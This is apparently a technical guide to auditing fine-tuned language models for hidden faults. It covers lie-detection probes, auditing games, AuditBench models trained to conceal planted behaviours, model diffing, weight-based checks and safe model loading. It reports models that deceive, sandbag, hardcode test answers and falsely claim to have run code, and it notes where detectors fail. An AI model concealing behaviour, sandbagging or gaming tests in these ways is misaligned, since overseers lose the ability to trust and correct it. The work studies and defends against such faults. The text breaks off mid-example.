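For wrong letters, adding the hidden layers made detection worse on Llama and Mistral, while the small drop on Qwen could be chance. Log-probabilities reflect the model's confidence in its reply, which may be similar for many kinds of lie. The hidden layers contain far more detail, and the probe may learn details specific to the lies it was trained on. More data sometimes made detection worse too. For probes with hidden layers, going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts improved detection of familiar lies by about 0.05 but lowered the average on new ones by 0.015 to 0.028. Still, the extra data helped in 4 of the 11 combinations of model and test set.

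Even Qwen's 0.87 is less impressive than it looks. Denials of knowing the answer made up 540 of Qwen's 571 lies but only 47 of its 2,000 honest replies, so a probe that only distinguished "no" from "yes" would have scored well. On the denials alone, the score was 0.62.

Some of the labels may be wrong. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) had a language model check Llama's wrong-letter replies, and its verdicts conflicted with 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest replies. They are unsure how much this matters. Even if all the conflicting labels were wrong, a perfect detector would still score about 0.77, so mislabelling alone can't explain the 0.49 score for Llama.

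Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar weakness in other detectors. They trained models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, where 0.5 is chance. Two kinds of activation probe and a classifier that used log-probabilities scored 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on trained lies. A language model that read the models' written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only cases in which the hidden belief appeared in that reasoning.

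One of those probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, although its balanced accuracy was 0.52. It tended to score lies higher than honest replies, but the cut-off that the researchers had set using ordinary replies no longer separated the two. AUROC is calculated without a cut-off, which a tester needs to decide whether a particular reply is a lie.

There may be no general sign of lying for a probe to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the easiest case as a single internal feature that is active whenever the model deceives, but expects that simpler kinds of deception will mostly have their own mechanisms. Training one probe for each kind isn't reliable either. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe meant for a given kind was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases.

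*Rift* (2026) claims the opposite, that a probe built on Qwen also detects deception in two other model families and the signal carries over to other formats and languages. But those lies, too, came from prompts, which were much longer than the honest ones. The researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length, which removes length as a clue, but the probe could still be detecting the request to lie. Goyal and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since on Llama the probes transferred best to the false self-descriptions, where some of the prompts also tell the model to lie.

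The insurer's tester could easily produce labelled examples of lies by telling the model to misstate the policy. A probe trained on them might detect other instructed lies very well but still miss a model that deceives customers without being told to.

### What to ask the owner for

To measure how often a model treats two groups differently, a tester should first ask for more queries and a way to check that the answers are genuine. The study supports an owner's refusal to reveal activations for this purpose.

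When a tester is looking for a known kind of lie and has labelled examples, it is reasonable to ask for activations from one layer near the output, and an owner who won't open the whole model could still agree to it. Recording the activations takes little computing time for whoever holds the weights. It took 2.4 hours of graphics-processor time for a total of about 20,800 transcripts across all four models. The tester shouldn't promise in return to certify that the model is honest, because the probes did so badly on new kinds of lie.

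An owner can't cite the small gains from deeper layers as a reason to withhold the weights. The study ran its probes without access to weights, gradients or training data, and without the ability to fine-tune the model, so it doesn't test Casper and colleagues' argument that gradients help a tester search for failures.

The published level curves are also too optimistic to show exactly how much of one resource can replace another. For each combination of resources, they plot the best of 64 runs, chosen by its score on the test set. A tester gets one run and can't tell whether it was lucky. For mid-sized text-only probes, the best run scored 0.02 to 0.04 above the mean with 3,000 transcripts and up to 0.05 above it with 560. On Mistral, using the best runs makes the benefit of full access look slightly smaller than it is, 0.19 instead of 0.21.

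Results from classifiers with 865 weights are a poor guide to what the insurer's tester would need, and even the four language models differed widely. But the insurer's base model is public, so the tester could run a small version of the study before negotiating. The tester would fine-tune a few copies of gpt-oss-20b to refuse certain valid claims, then check how much access and how many letters are needed to find the fault.

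## Finding hidden behaviours in fine-tuned language models

A common way to test auditors is to plant a fault in a model and ask them to find it, as the insurer's tester might do with copies of gpt-oss-20b. The faults here are hidden behaviours, which are tendencies that a model acquired in training and does not disclose when asked.

### The auditing game of 2025

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set a pattern for later studies. They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. They taught it 52 invented claims about what reward models give high scores to, such as recipes that include chocolate, and then trained it to conceal all this. Four teams who knew nothing about the training had to work out what was wrong with the model.

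The three teams with access to the weights and the training data all found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send queries, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained on one model's activations to break them into features that people can try to interpret. Because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, the game doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

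People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), researchers at Anthropic replaced the teams with an investigator agent, a language model that uses a set of tools to run an audit. It found the objective in 13% of runs, and its most useful tools were those for reading the model's internals and searching its training data. The agent tended to fixate on its first idea, but running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent.

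Auditors did much worse in a game about sandbagging, where a model has learned to underperform on certain tests. They had to say which of five models were sandbagging and on what, and they got one right (Kocher, West and colleagues, *Diff Mining*, 2026).

### The 56 models of AuditBench

Comparing diagnostic tools takes more than one or two models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to make 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are easy to notice, while others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another leans towards Russia's interests in conversations about policy.

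The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained the transcript models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the document models on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional assistant had shown the behaviour. The model learns from these documents that it is the assistant they describe.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that, at this stage, the document models admitted the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript models on about 9%. They collected prompts that drew confessions, rewrote the replies to remove them, and used the results to train the models in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only trains a model to imitate the rewritten replies. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also trains it away from the original confessions, and cut the rates to about 2% for the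 document models and 1% for the transcript models. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession gives 56 models.

The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model far less capable than the GPT-6 Astra that audited the stroke models. It could chat with the target in all 13 configurations and had one extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per model.

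This scoring is generous, because an owner who received such a list would have ten suspected faults, of which perhaps one was planted. The agent's instructions also stated that the model had a planted behaviour, and every model did, so the success rates don't measure false alarms on healthy models.

### Which tools helped

Several of the tools change how the tester talks to the model. With prefilling, the tester writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Text completion drops the chat format, so the model continues raw text. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In the "scaffolded" version of each tool, a second language model writes varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results.

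The white-box tools use activations. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations to push replies toward a trait such as honesty. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain words. The agent also tried sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into next-token predictions.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
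|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's internals, but the tester has to control the exact text that goes into the model, including the markers that separate one speaker from the next. A chat window isn't enough for this. An owner that runs its own model, like the insurer, can easily give testers this control.

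The results behind these averages varied widely between models. Scaffolded text completion found 86.6% of the behaviours in document models with SFT and 82.6% in those with KTO. This makes sense because these models learned their behaviour from plain documents and tend to write more of the same when they continue raw text. On transcript models, the gains were modest with SFT and mostly vanished with KTO, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points and nine of the twelve did worse.

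White-box tools also had mixed results. On document models with SFT, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On transcript models with SFT, they changed it by less than a percentage point, and on models with KTO they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The 896 runs per tool cover only 14 behaviours, so differences this small could partly depend on which behaviours the researchers chose.

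The choice of tool can greatly affect how often an agent finds a particular behaviour. One document model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. With ordinary chat, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders raised that to 8, because they listed AI governance features that gave the agent a topic to ask about. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion to 15.

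The favouritism towards Anthropic staff is harder to guess, and no white-box tool helped with it. But when the agent used scaffolded user sampling, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared the model's replies to staff of different companies and found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on a transcript model. It is a little surprising that the users' side of the conversations revealed anything, because the training had adjusted only the assistant's side.

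### Why good evidence goes to waste

Some tools produced accurate evidence about a behaviour when the researchers tested them in isolation, but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

The agent often barely used the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. When it could prefill the model's reply, it often used words the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps mainly because it runs the tool for the agent.

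Tools can also distract the agent. Agents with Petri's transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of the runs with transcripts, they used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Steering models towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

Sometimes the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model wrote programs that passed the tests for an impossible problem by listing the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was very close to the actual behaviour, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries of another model described enthusiasm that grew with each message, which the agent mistook for flattery.

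More capable agents may waste less. But the results are a reason not to judge a diagnostic tool by its output alone, especially if the person who will read that output has never used the tool.

### Comparing the model with its base

None of these tools needs the base model. If it is available, the tester can run both models on the same text and see what fine-tuning changed, an approach known as model diffing. Kocher and colleagues' method uses the logit difference

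Δ(v, x) = z_FT(v, x) − z_B(v, x),

where z_FT and z_B are the logits that the fine-tuned model and the base model give token v after text x.

Suppose the insurer's training letters included several fraud cases. The tester gives both models the unrelated text "The train was", and we assume for simplicity that only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Base logit | Fine-tuned logit | Difference | Base probability | Fine-tuned probability |
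|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| late | 5.0 | 5.1 | +0.1 | 73% | 76% |
| full | 4.0 | 3.9 | −0.1 | 27% | 23% |
| fraud | −3.0 | 0.0 | +3.0 | 0.02% | 0.5% |

The word "fraud" stands out immediately in the column of differences, but a tester reading replies would see it only about once in 200 tries and would probably attribute it to chance.

Diff Mining repeats this on ordinary web text. With the recommended settings, it takes the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 passages, records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and finds which tokens are recorded most often. Log-probabilities would work equally well, since at any one position they differ from logits by the same amount for every token. But the interface has to return them for the whole vocabulary, because one that returned only the 20 most likely tokens would usually leave out "fraud".

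Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a public copy of the model from the 2025 auditing game. The top tokens related to at least a third of the 52 invented claims and included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements. The most frequent was "AI", which fits the theme of the claims as a whole. Spanish passages produced colour words, which matches the invented claim that reward models give higher scores to Spanish replies containing them.

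However, the researchers already had the list of claims when they looked for matches. They matched the token "math" to a claim that reward models favour responses saying maths can be difficult, which nobody could have guessed from the token. Diff Mining gives a tester topics to ask about, and Kocher and colleagues recommend it as one of the first steps in an audit.

A tester can also amplify the difference and have the model generate text. If the tester adds twice the difference to the fine-tuned logits in the example, "fraud" rises to 6.0, ahead of "late" at 5.3, and becomes the most likely word. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses this kind of amplification under the name adversarial decoding. The method also works without the base model, using a model given a safety prompt for comparison instead.

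The same paper compares the weights themselves. For example, a grid of four weights might have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) in the base model and (2.4, 1.2) and (0.2, 3.1) in the fine-tuned one. The differences are (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1). All four weights changed, but the second row of differences is half the first, so a single pattern describes the whole change. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any grid of differences into a sum of such patterns, ordered by size, and the paper's method keeps only the largest.

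This method isolated the planted behaviours substantially better than earlier methods on AuditBench's document models, but stayed close to the baseline on the transcript models. Adversarial decoding performed about as well as SVD. The document models were also easier for AuditBench's agent, so a good result on them is weak evidence of performance on harder cases.

Every method of this kind misses faults that were already in the base model. If gpt-oss-20b had a fault before the insurer fine-tuned it, the fault would be in both models and would cancel out in the subtraction.

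### Checking weights without running the model

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that tests a custom model without running it. TRACE checks only whether someone fine-tuned the model to comply with harmful requests.

The tester fine-tunes several copies of the base model on harmful compliance, several on refusals and several on harmless tasks. The tester then averages the weight changes of the harmful copies into a vector μ_C, and those of the other two groups into a vector μ_N. Finally, the tester finds the non-negative numbers a and b that bring aμ_C + bμ_N as close as possible to the custom model's weight change, and calculates the score as a/(a + b).

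If a model had only two weights, μ_C might be (3, 1) and μ_N might be (1, 3). A custom model whose weights changed by (2.5, 1.5) would then have a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, and its score would be 0.75. The score rises with the share of harmful examples in the training data but is not equal to it. On four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the rank correlation between the score and that share was at least 0.986.

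The most convincing test used pairs of models trained on the same prompts in the same order, one to comply with the harmful prompts and the other to refuse them. TRACE separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.988, so it detects more than exposure to harmful text. When harmful examples made up 5% of the training data, the AUROC was still above 0.99. Four to eight reference copies of each kind worked nearly as well as the full set of 16.

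TRACE did badly on a fault it had no reference for. Bao and colleagues trained models to write toxic replies only when the prompt contained a certain nonsense word. The models did so almost every time the word appeared, and at most 0.5% of their replies to other prompts were toxic. TRACE's AUROC was 0.232, well below chance, so the poisoned models tended to score lower than the clean ones. References with the same kind of trigger raised the AUROC to 0.721.

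A low score therefore clears a model only of the fault in the reference set. The insurer's tester would need new references, such as copies of gpt-oss-20b trained to refuse valid claims, and it is unknown whether this would work as well. Bao and colleagues also tested only supervised fine-tuning, but developers often use reinforcement learning too.

### Training a model to describe what it learned

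In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) build on the fact that many models admitted their behaviour before they were trained not to. The team fine-tuned about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. They then trained one adapter that can be added to any of these copies to make it describe its behaviour in reply to a general question. A second round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. The tester adds the finished adapter to a new fine-tune of the same base model and asks the same questions.

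On AuditBench, an agent with this tool succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the best rival, but Sheshadri and colleagues' current figure for scaffolded text completion is 58.0%, so the lead may be only about one percentage point. The adapter also produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, even though they had been trained not to confess, which is clearer evidence that the method works.

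On the copy of the auditing-game model, the adapter brought out 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 when the researchers asked without it. But in 100 replies, the model never said that it was trying to score well with reward models, so an owner would have learned about some odd habits but not their common cause.

The adapter also produces false reports. On the two sandbagging models, 33.0% of replies with the adapter mentioned something like sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of replies from comparable models that don't sandbag. The adapter is also less likely to report a behaviour that was already in the base model when the adapter was trained. It reported such behaviour in 8% to 10% of replies, compared with 22% to 26% when the behaviour came from later fine-tuning.

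The main burden is building the training set, since an adapter for Llama does not work on gpt-oss-20b and the tester would have to fine-tune hundreds of copies again. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) enlarge a limited set by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned copies. The averaged model tends to have both behaviours, so it can serve as a new training example with a combined description. On the AuditBench models built from Qwen3-14B, a smaller public model, this raised the share of correct self-descriptions by 4.7 percentage points, from about 15% to about 20%.

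Most of the gain came on the transcript models, where it was 5.1 points with SFT and 7.3 with KTO. On document models with KTO, it was only 0.4 points. Scaffolded text completion had found most of the behaviours in models of that type, though on the larger Llama. The two methods may therefore be worth using together.

Averaging can't produce a behaviour that none of the copies has. Boëlle and colleagues also expect trouble with models fine-tuned in very different ways, such as by reinforcement learning. But they see a commercial advantage, because a company could train one such adapter and use it on every later fine-tune of the same base model. The adapter and the custom model's weights must be on the same machine, however, so either the owner has to share the model or the tester has to share the adapter.

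### Fine-tuning as a test

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses how readily a model learns a behaviour as a clue. The tester writes a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and fine-tunes the model on them, updating only a small random share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't.

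The measure is R = e_p/e_1, where e_p is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training a share p of its weights, and e_1 is the same quantity after training all of them. If a judge scores the replies at 60 with 5% of the weights trained and at 80 with all of them trained, R is 0.75. The choice of p matters a lot because no model learns anything if p is too small, and all of them do if it is too large.

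Kane and colleagues trained five small models to misbehave only when told in the system prompt that nobody would review their replies. Each had a control trained on the same user prompts but with sound replies. Ten standard attacks, including prefilling, did not distinguish the models from their controls, but training 5% of the weights did so for all five pairs.

The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly at 10% to 20%. The examples were related to the planted behaviours but did not show the behaviours themselves. For the model sceptical about AI laws, they showed an assistant dismissing a company's internal safety checks. However, the researchers had picked models that showed their behaviour clearly. The original Qwen also had no fine-tuning on these topics, so part of the difference may come from mere familiarity with the subject.

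A tester using Kane and colleagues' method has to suspect a behaviour before looking for it, and a positive result doesn't show what triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method gives false results or compare it with other tools in a realistic audit. Each run on the small models took only 14 to 89 minutes on one graphics processor. They suggest that a company that offers fine-tuning through an interface could add an option to train only part of the weights, so that a tester could run the test without seeing the weights.

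| Method | Access to the custom model | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | Queries in raw text | A second language model to write prompts |
| Activation oracle | Activations | An oracle trained for the same base model |
| Diff Mining | Logits or log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary | The base model |
| Adversarial decoding | Logits | The base model, or a model with a safety prompt |
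| SVD of weight differences | Weights | The base model's weights |
| TRACE | Weights, or those of some layers | The base model's weights and a set of reference fine-tunes |
| Introspection adapter | Permission to add an adapter and send queries | Hundreds of fine-tunes of the same base with known behaviours |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Permission to train a chosen share of the weights | Examples of the suspected behaviour, and control models or control behaviours |

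### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Minder, Dumas and colleagues argue in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2026) that models with one planted behaviour are unrealistically easy to diagnose. A model trained almost only on cake recipes shows traces of cake in its activations even on unrelated text. Their method, which compares a model's average activations before and after fine-tuning, worked less well when ordinary text was mixed into the fine-tuning data, a mixture they consider more realistic. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults emerged more diffusely.

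Kocher and colleagues answered by diluting the fine-tuning text with up to two parts of ordinary text for every part of the original, and Diff Mining beat the older method at every ratio. Bao and colleagues ran TRACE on models fine-tuned on 10,000 varied examples, a hundred times as many as in their main experiments, and the score still closely followed the share of harmful data on the two models they tested. Both results show that a signal can survive some dilution, but in both cases the researchers had put the fault into the data themselves.

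AuditBench is some evidence against the objection, because nearly every tool failed on its models trained on transcripts and with KTO, even though their training was narrow. These models may be harder to test than an ordinary custom model in one respect, because they were trained to hide their behaviour. Nobody trained the insurer's model to do that, so the tester should at least try asking it.

Behaviours that nobody planted provide better evidence. Google's Gemma 3 sometimes writes as if in distress after several rounds of conversation. Kane and colleagues found that it learned to do so openly from 15% to 25% of the trainable weights, while two comparable models did not. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for that behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which a large search had never found in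 the model. This evidence covers only the distress and the false claims about code, and other researchers had already discovered both.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, come closest to the insurer's situation. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a public model library. Most fine-tuning is done for reasons unrelated to safety, but it can weaken a model's refusals as a side effect. They gave each model and its base model 1,523 harmful requests, had a language model score every reply from 1 to 5 for compliance, and recorded how the average score changed in each of 13 categories. Then they trained introspection adapters to describe those changes.

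The adapters also worked on new models and new categories. A version that processes the base model's output and the fine-tuned change separately generally did better than the standard kind, but it requires the owner to have kept the fine-tuning in a separate adapter. The right answers all came from test prompts, so the study can't show whether an adapter would report a change that such prompts miss.

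White-box tools did less well on natural behaviours in another project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Its system, CHIVE, finds unexpected behaviours in language models and tests what causes them by editing the prompt. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted the effects of these edits no better than agents that had only read the conversation. Such predictions are a large part of explaining a fault, though making them is a different task from finding one.

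The insurer's model is itself a narrow fine-tune, so its training probably left clear traces. In AuditBench, fine-tuning mainly taught the planted behaviour, but the insurer's model mainly learned to write claims letters, so its traces would reflect that task rather than the refusals. Diff Mining would probably list "claim", "policy" and "premium" long before anything that explained the refusals.

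A second copy of gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuned on claims letters that the insurer has checked, might be a better baseline than the original. Both copies would have learned to write claims letters, so most of the differences due to learning that task would cancel out. Kane and colleagues' five small models had controls like this, but an insurer would first have to find enough letters it was sure were correct.

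## Loading a custom model into an interpretability platform

A tester can use methods that read activations only if the model runs in software that gives access to them. Suppose the insurer has a second, larger custom model, fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The tester wants to train a probe to distinguish letters about covered claims from letters about uncovered ones. The model has 70 billion weights and 80 layers, and each layer outputs 8,192 activations per token. The tester plans to load the model into an interpretability platform, software for reading and changing activations while a model runs.

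### Files that can run code

The tester first has to decide whether the file is safe to open. Many developers save models in Pickle, a Python file format. A Pickle file contains instructions that the computer follows to rebuild an object when it loads the file. Some instructions import a function and call it, and legitimate files need this to rebuild complicated objects. An attacker can use the same instructions to steal or change the tester's data before anyone sends the model a prompt.

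The safetensors format prevents a model file from running code when it is loaded, because it stores only grids of numbers with their names, shapes and number types. It doesn't protect against behaviour the model has learned. Someone could save any of the 56 AuditBench models as a safetensors file, and it would open safely with its planted behaviour intact.

Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained Pickle-based files, 9,544 in total. Their publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so using Pickle is not a sign of bad intent.

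Hugging Face scans such files for dangerous instructions. Of the 8,859 files with a scan result, it labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". A user who loaded only "safe" files would give up a third of the total. Even a file labelled "unsafe" may not contain malware, and Qin and colleagues counted all 21 as harmless when they compared scanners.

Most scanners check the names of the functions that a file would import against lists of safe or dangerous ones. This causes false alarms, because a function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. Three existing scanners produced these results:

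| Scanner | Share of files it could scan | Share of harmless files flagged, among those scanned |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Fickling flagged nearly every file, so its warnings are almost meaningless here. ModelScan gave few false alarms but could not scan three in ten files. All three scanners also failed to read some of the malicious files, so a tester should treat a failed scan as a reason not to open the file.

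Qin and colleagues built a scanner that traces the instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then analyses their purpose. It caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones, or about seven. By the 3/n rule, a scanner that catches 92 out of 92 could still miss about 3% of similar files. This estimate may not apply to new attacks, because attackers can design them to get past a known scanner.

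A restricted loader is stricter because it runs only functions on an approved list, but it also rejects some harmless files. One such loader, PickleBall, failed to open 51 of 252 harmless models.

The insurer's tester can avoid most of this by asking for a safetensors file. If the insurer only has a Pickle file, it can convert the file on its own computers. Opening the file is less risky for the insurer than for the tester because the insurer made it.

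### Code that comes with the model

Running a model from its weight file requires a program that defines how to combine the numbers. For Llama, that program is part of Transformers, Hugging Face's software library for running models. Owners who change a model's architecture often have to supply their own program. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) found custom loading code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. On two other model hubs, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, every available repository relied on it.

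Safetensors doesn't protect the tester from a model's custom code, because the tester runs that code on purpose. A tester who needs the code should read it first, then run it on an isolated machine with no network connection, no passwords and no other client's model. TransformerLens, one platform the tester might use, disables custom code by default.

Fine-tuning normally changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so the insurer's model should run on the standard Llama code. If the upload includes any other code, the tester can reasonably ask why.

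### Fitting 70 billion weights into memory

The memory needed for the weights is their number times the bytes used for each.

| Number format | Bytes per weight | Memory for 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| 8-bit | 1 | 70 GB |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 35 GB |

Owners usually share models in 16-bit form. Quantisation produces the 8-bit and 4-bit versions by rounding the weights to fewer possible values. A 4-bit model takes up a little more space than the table shows because it also stores the scales used for rounding. QuantLLM's *Loading Models*, the guide to a small software library, estimates its size at about 40 GB.

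Two graphics processors with 80 GB each could hold the 16-bit model, leaving 20 GB for activations and everything else. Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) used five 48 GB processors in *eDIF*, or 240 GB in total, for a model of almost the same size that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from Llama. They had to find the right number of processors for each model by trial and error.

The default settings can double the memory required. TransformerLens' reference page *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* gives 32-bit numbers as the default. A tester who doesn't change this would need 280 GB, more than those five processors have.

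### How the platforms reach the activations

The same parts have different names in different model architectures. The list of layers is called "transformer.h" in GPT-2 and "model.layers" in Llama, so code written for one fails on the other. Platforms solve this with hook points, which are named places in a model where a tool can read or change activations.

TransformerLens used to rewrite every architecture in its own code to get uniform hook points. Each new architecture took a lot of work, and any difference from the original program could introduce errors. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes a new design that runs the original Hugging Face model and adds a layer of standard names. It supported 48 architectures when it was released in April 2026, and TransformerLens now lists more than 50 architecture families and 9,000 models. The insurer's model doesn't have to be one of the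 9,000, because TransformerLens also accepts a model that the user has already loaded, even a quantised one.

NNsight also runs the original model, and it works with custom architectures written in PyTorch, the programming library behind most current models. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues designed it to separate an experiment from the computer that runs the model (*NNsight and NDIF*, 2024). The tester writes something like "run this letter and save the output of layer 60", and NNsight turns this into an intervention graph, a list of operations to insert into the model's computation. The tester can run the graph locally or send it to a remote server.

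The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free public service that runs such requests. But it shares preloaded models among many users, and NDIF says all of these models are open for public use, so it isn't suitable for the insurer's private model. Its computers are also reserved for research and education users with a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Anyone can use NNsight on their own hardware.

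Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, released its own platform, interp-engine, in August 2026. It is built on vLLM, a program for serving models to many users quickly. Serving programs tend to switch off features that were programmable during development to make the model much cheaper to run (*vLLM Hook v0*, 2026). interp-engine restores access to activations at 34 standard hook points. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, reports over 40 times the throughput of Transformers on one large model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. In a demonstration on the same model, interp-engine finished a single piece of text about seven times faster. These are the developer's own measurements, but even the smaller gain would help a tester with thousands of letters to process.

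| Platform | Architectures | Private weights | Check against a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNsight | PyTorch models, including custom ones | Yes, on the user's hardware | Runs the original model |
| NDIF's public service | Those of the models it hosts | No | Runs the original model |
| TransformerLens 3 | More than 50 families | Yes, as a preloaded model | Compares outputs with the Hugging Face model |
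| interp-engine | More than 50 validated models | Yes, if vLLM can load them and the hook points fit | Compares outputs with Transformers and other platforms |

vLLM's *Supported Models* says that it can load custom models that are compatible with Transformers. That should cover a fine-tuned Llama. A model with a new kind of layer might load but lack some of interp-engine's hook points.

Running the original model removes one source of error, but library updates can introduce others. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a Transformers update that changed what the layers of Llama and Qwen models return. The layers used to return a tuple with the activations as its first item, and now they return the activations directly. Code that takes the first item used to get the activations for every text in a batch, but now gets only those for the first text. The program may keep running, and Dumas reports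 that the change silently broke many experiments.

nnterp, which adds standard names to NNsight, tests each model when it loads. It checks that the activations have the expected shape and that changing them affects the output, among other things. These tests caught the problem on the day of the update. Users can also run them on custom models and supply their own list of names if the model's parts have unusual ones. The insurer's smaller model would work too, since nnterp supports gpt-oss, though not yet for reading attention probabilities (how strongly each token draws on earlier ones). Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs.

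### Matching the owner's results

The insurer's model is not among the 9,000 models or the 50 validated ones. Before looking for faults, the tester should confirm that the uploaded model gives the same results as it does on the insurer's servers. The insurer could send 20 letters, the exact tokens its system produced from them, and the log-probabilities of the replies. Tiny differences are normal because computers can add the same numbers in a different order and round differently, but large ones usually mean the set-ups differ.

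The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, is a good first thing to check. In many models, "Hello", "hello" and " hello" (with a leading space) are three different tokens, so text assembled from several pieces may split differently from the same text in one piece. TransformerLens also puts a start token before the text by default, even for models trained without one. If the tester counted positions without it, every position is off by one and the probe reads the wrong token's activations. The function that generates replies ignores this setting, so a tester could get normal replies and still analyse the wrong positions.

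The chat template wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking. The insurer may have trained the model with its own template and a standing instruction such as "You draft replies to claims". If the tester uses Llama's default template instead, the wrongful refusals could disappear or new ones could appear. Using a template also changes the activations at the end of the prompt, because the last token is usually a marker that introduces the reply instead of the last word of the letter. Leaving out the template can be useful, as it was for text completion in AuditBench, but the tester should do it on purpose and say so in the report.

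Some platforms also change the weights to make them easier to analyse. In TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, one such change subtracts the average logit from every logit. If three tokens have logits of 4, 3 and 1, the average is 2.67 and the new logits are 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67. The probabilities stay the same, because subtracting c from every logit z divides every exp(z) by exp(c), which cancels out in the softmax. But the logits no longer match the insurer's, and other changes in the same mode alter the activations. A probe trained with this mode on could fail with it off. The documentation recommends the mode for the logit lens and the raw weights for comparisons with the original model.

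Quantisation is harder to undo because it discards information. Suppose a simple method rounds every weight to the nearest 0.01.

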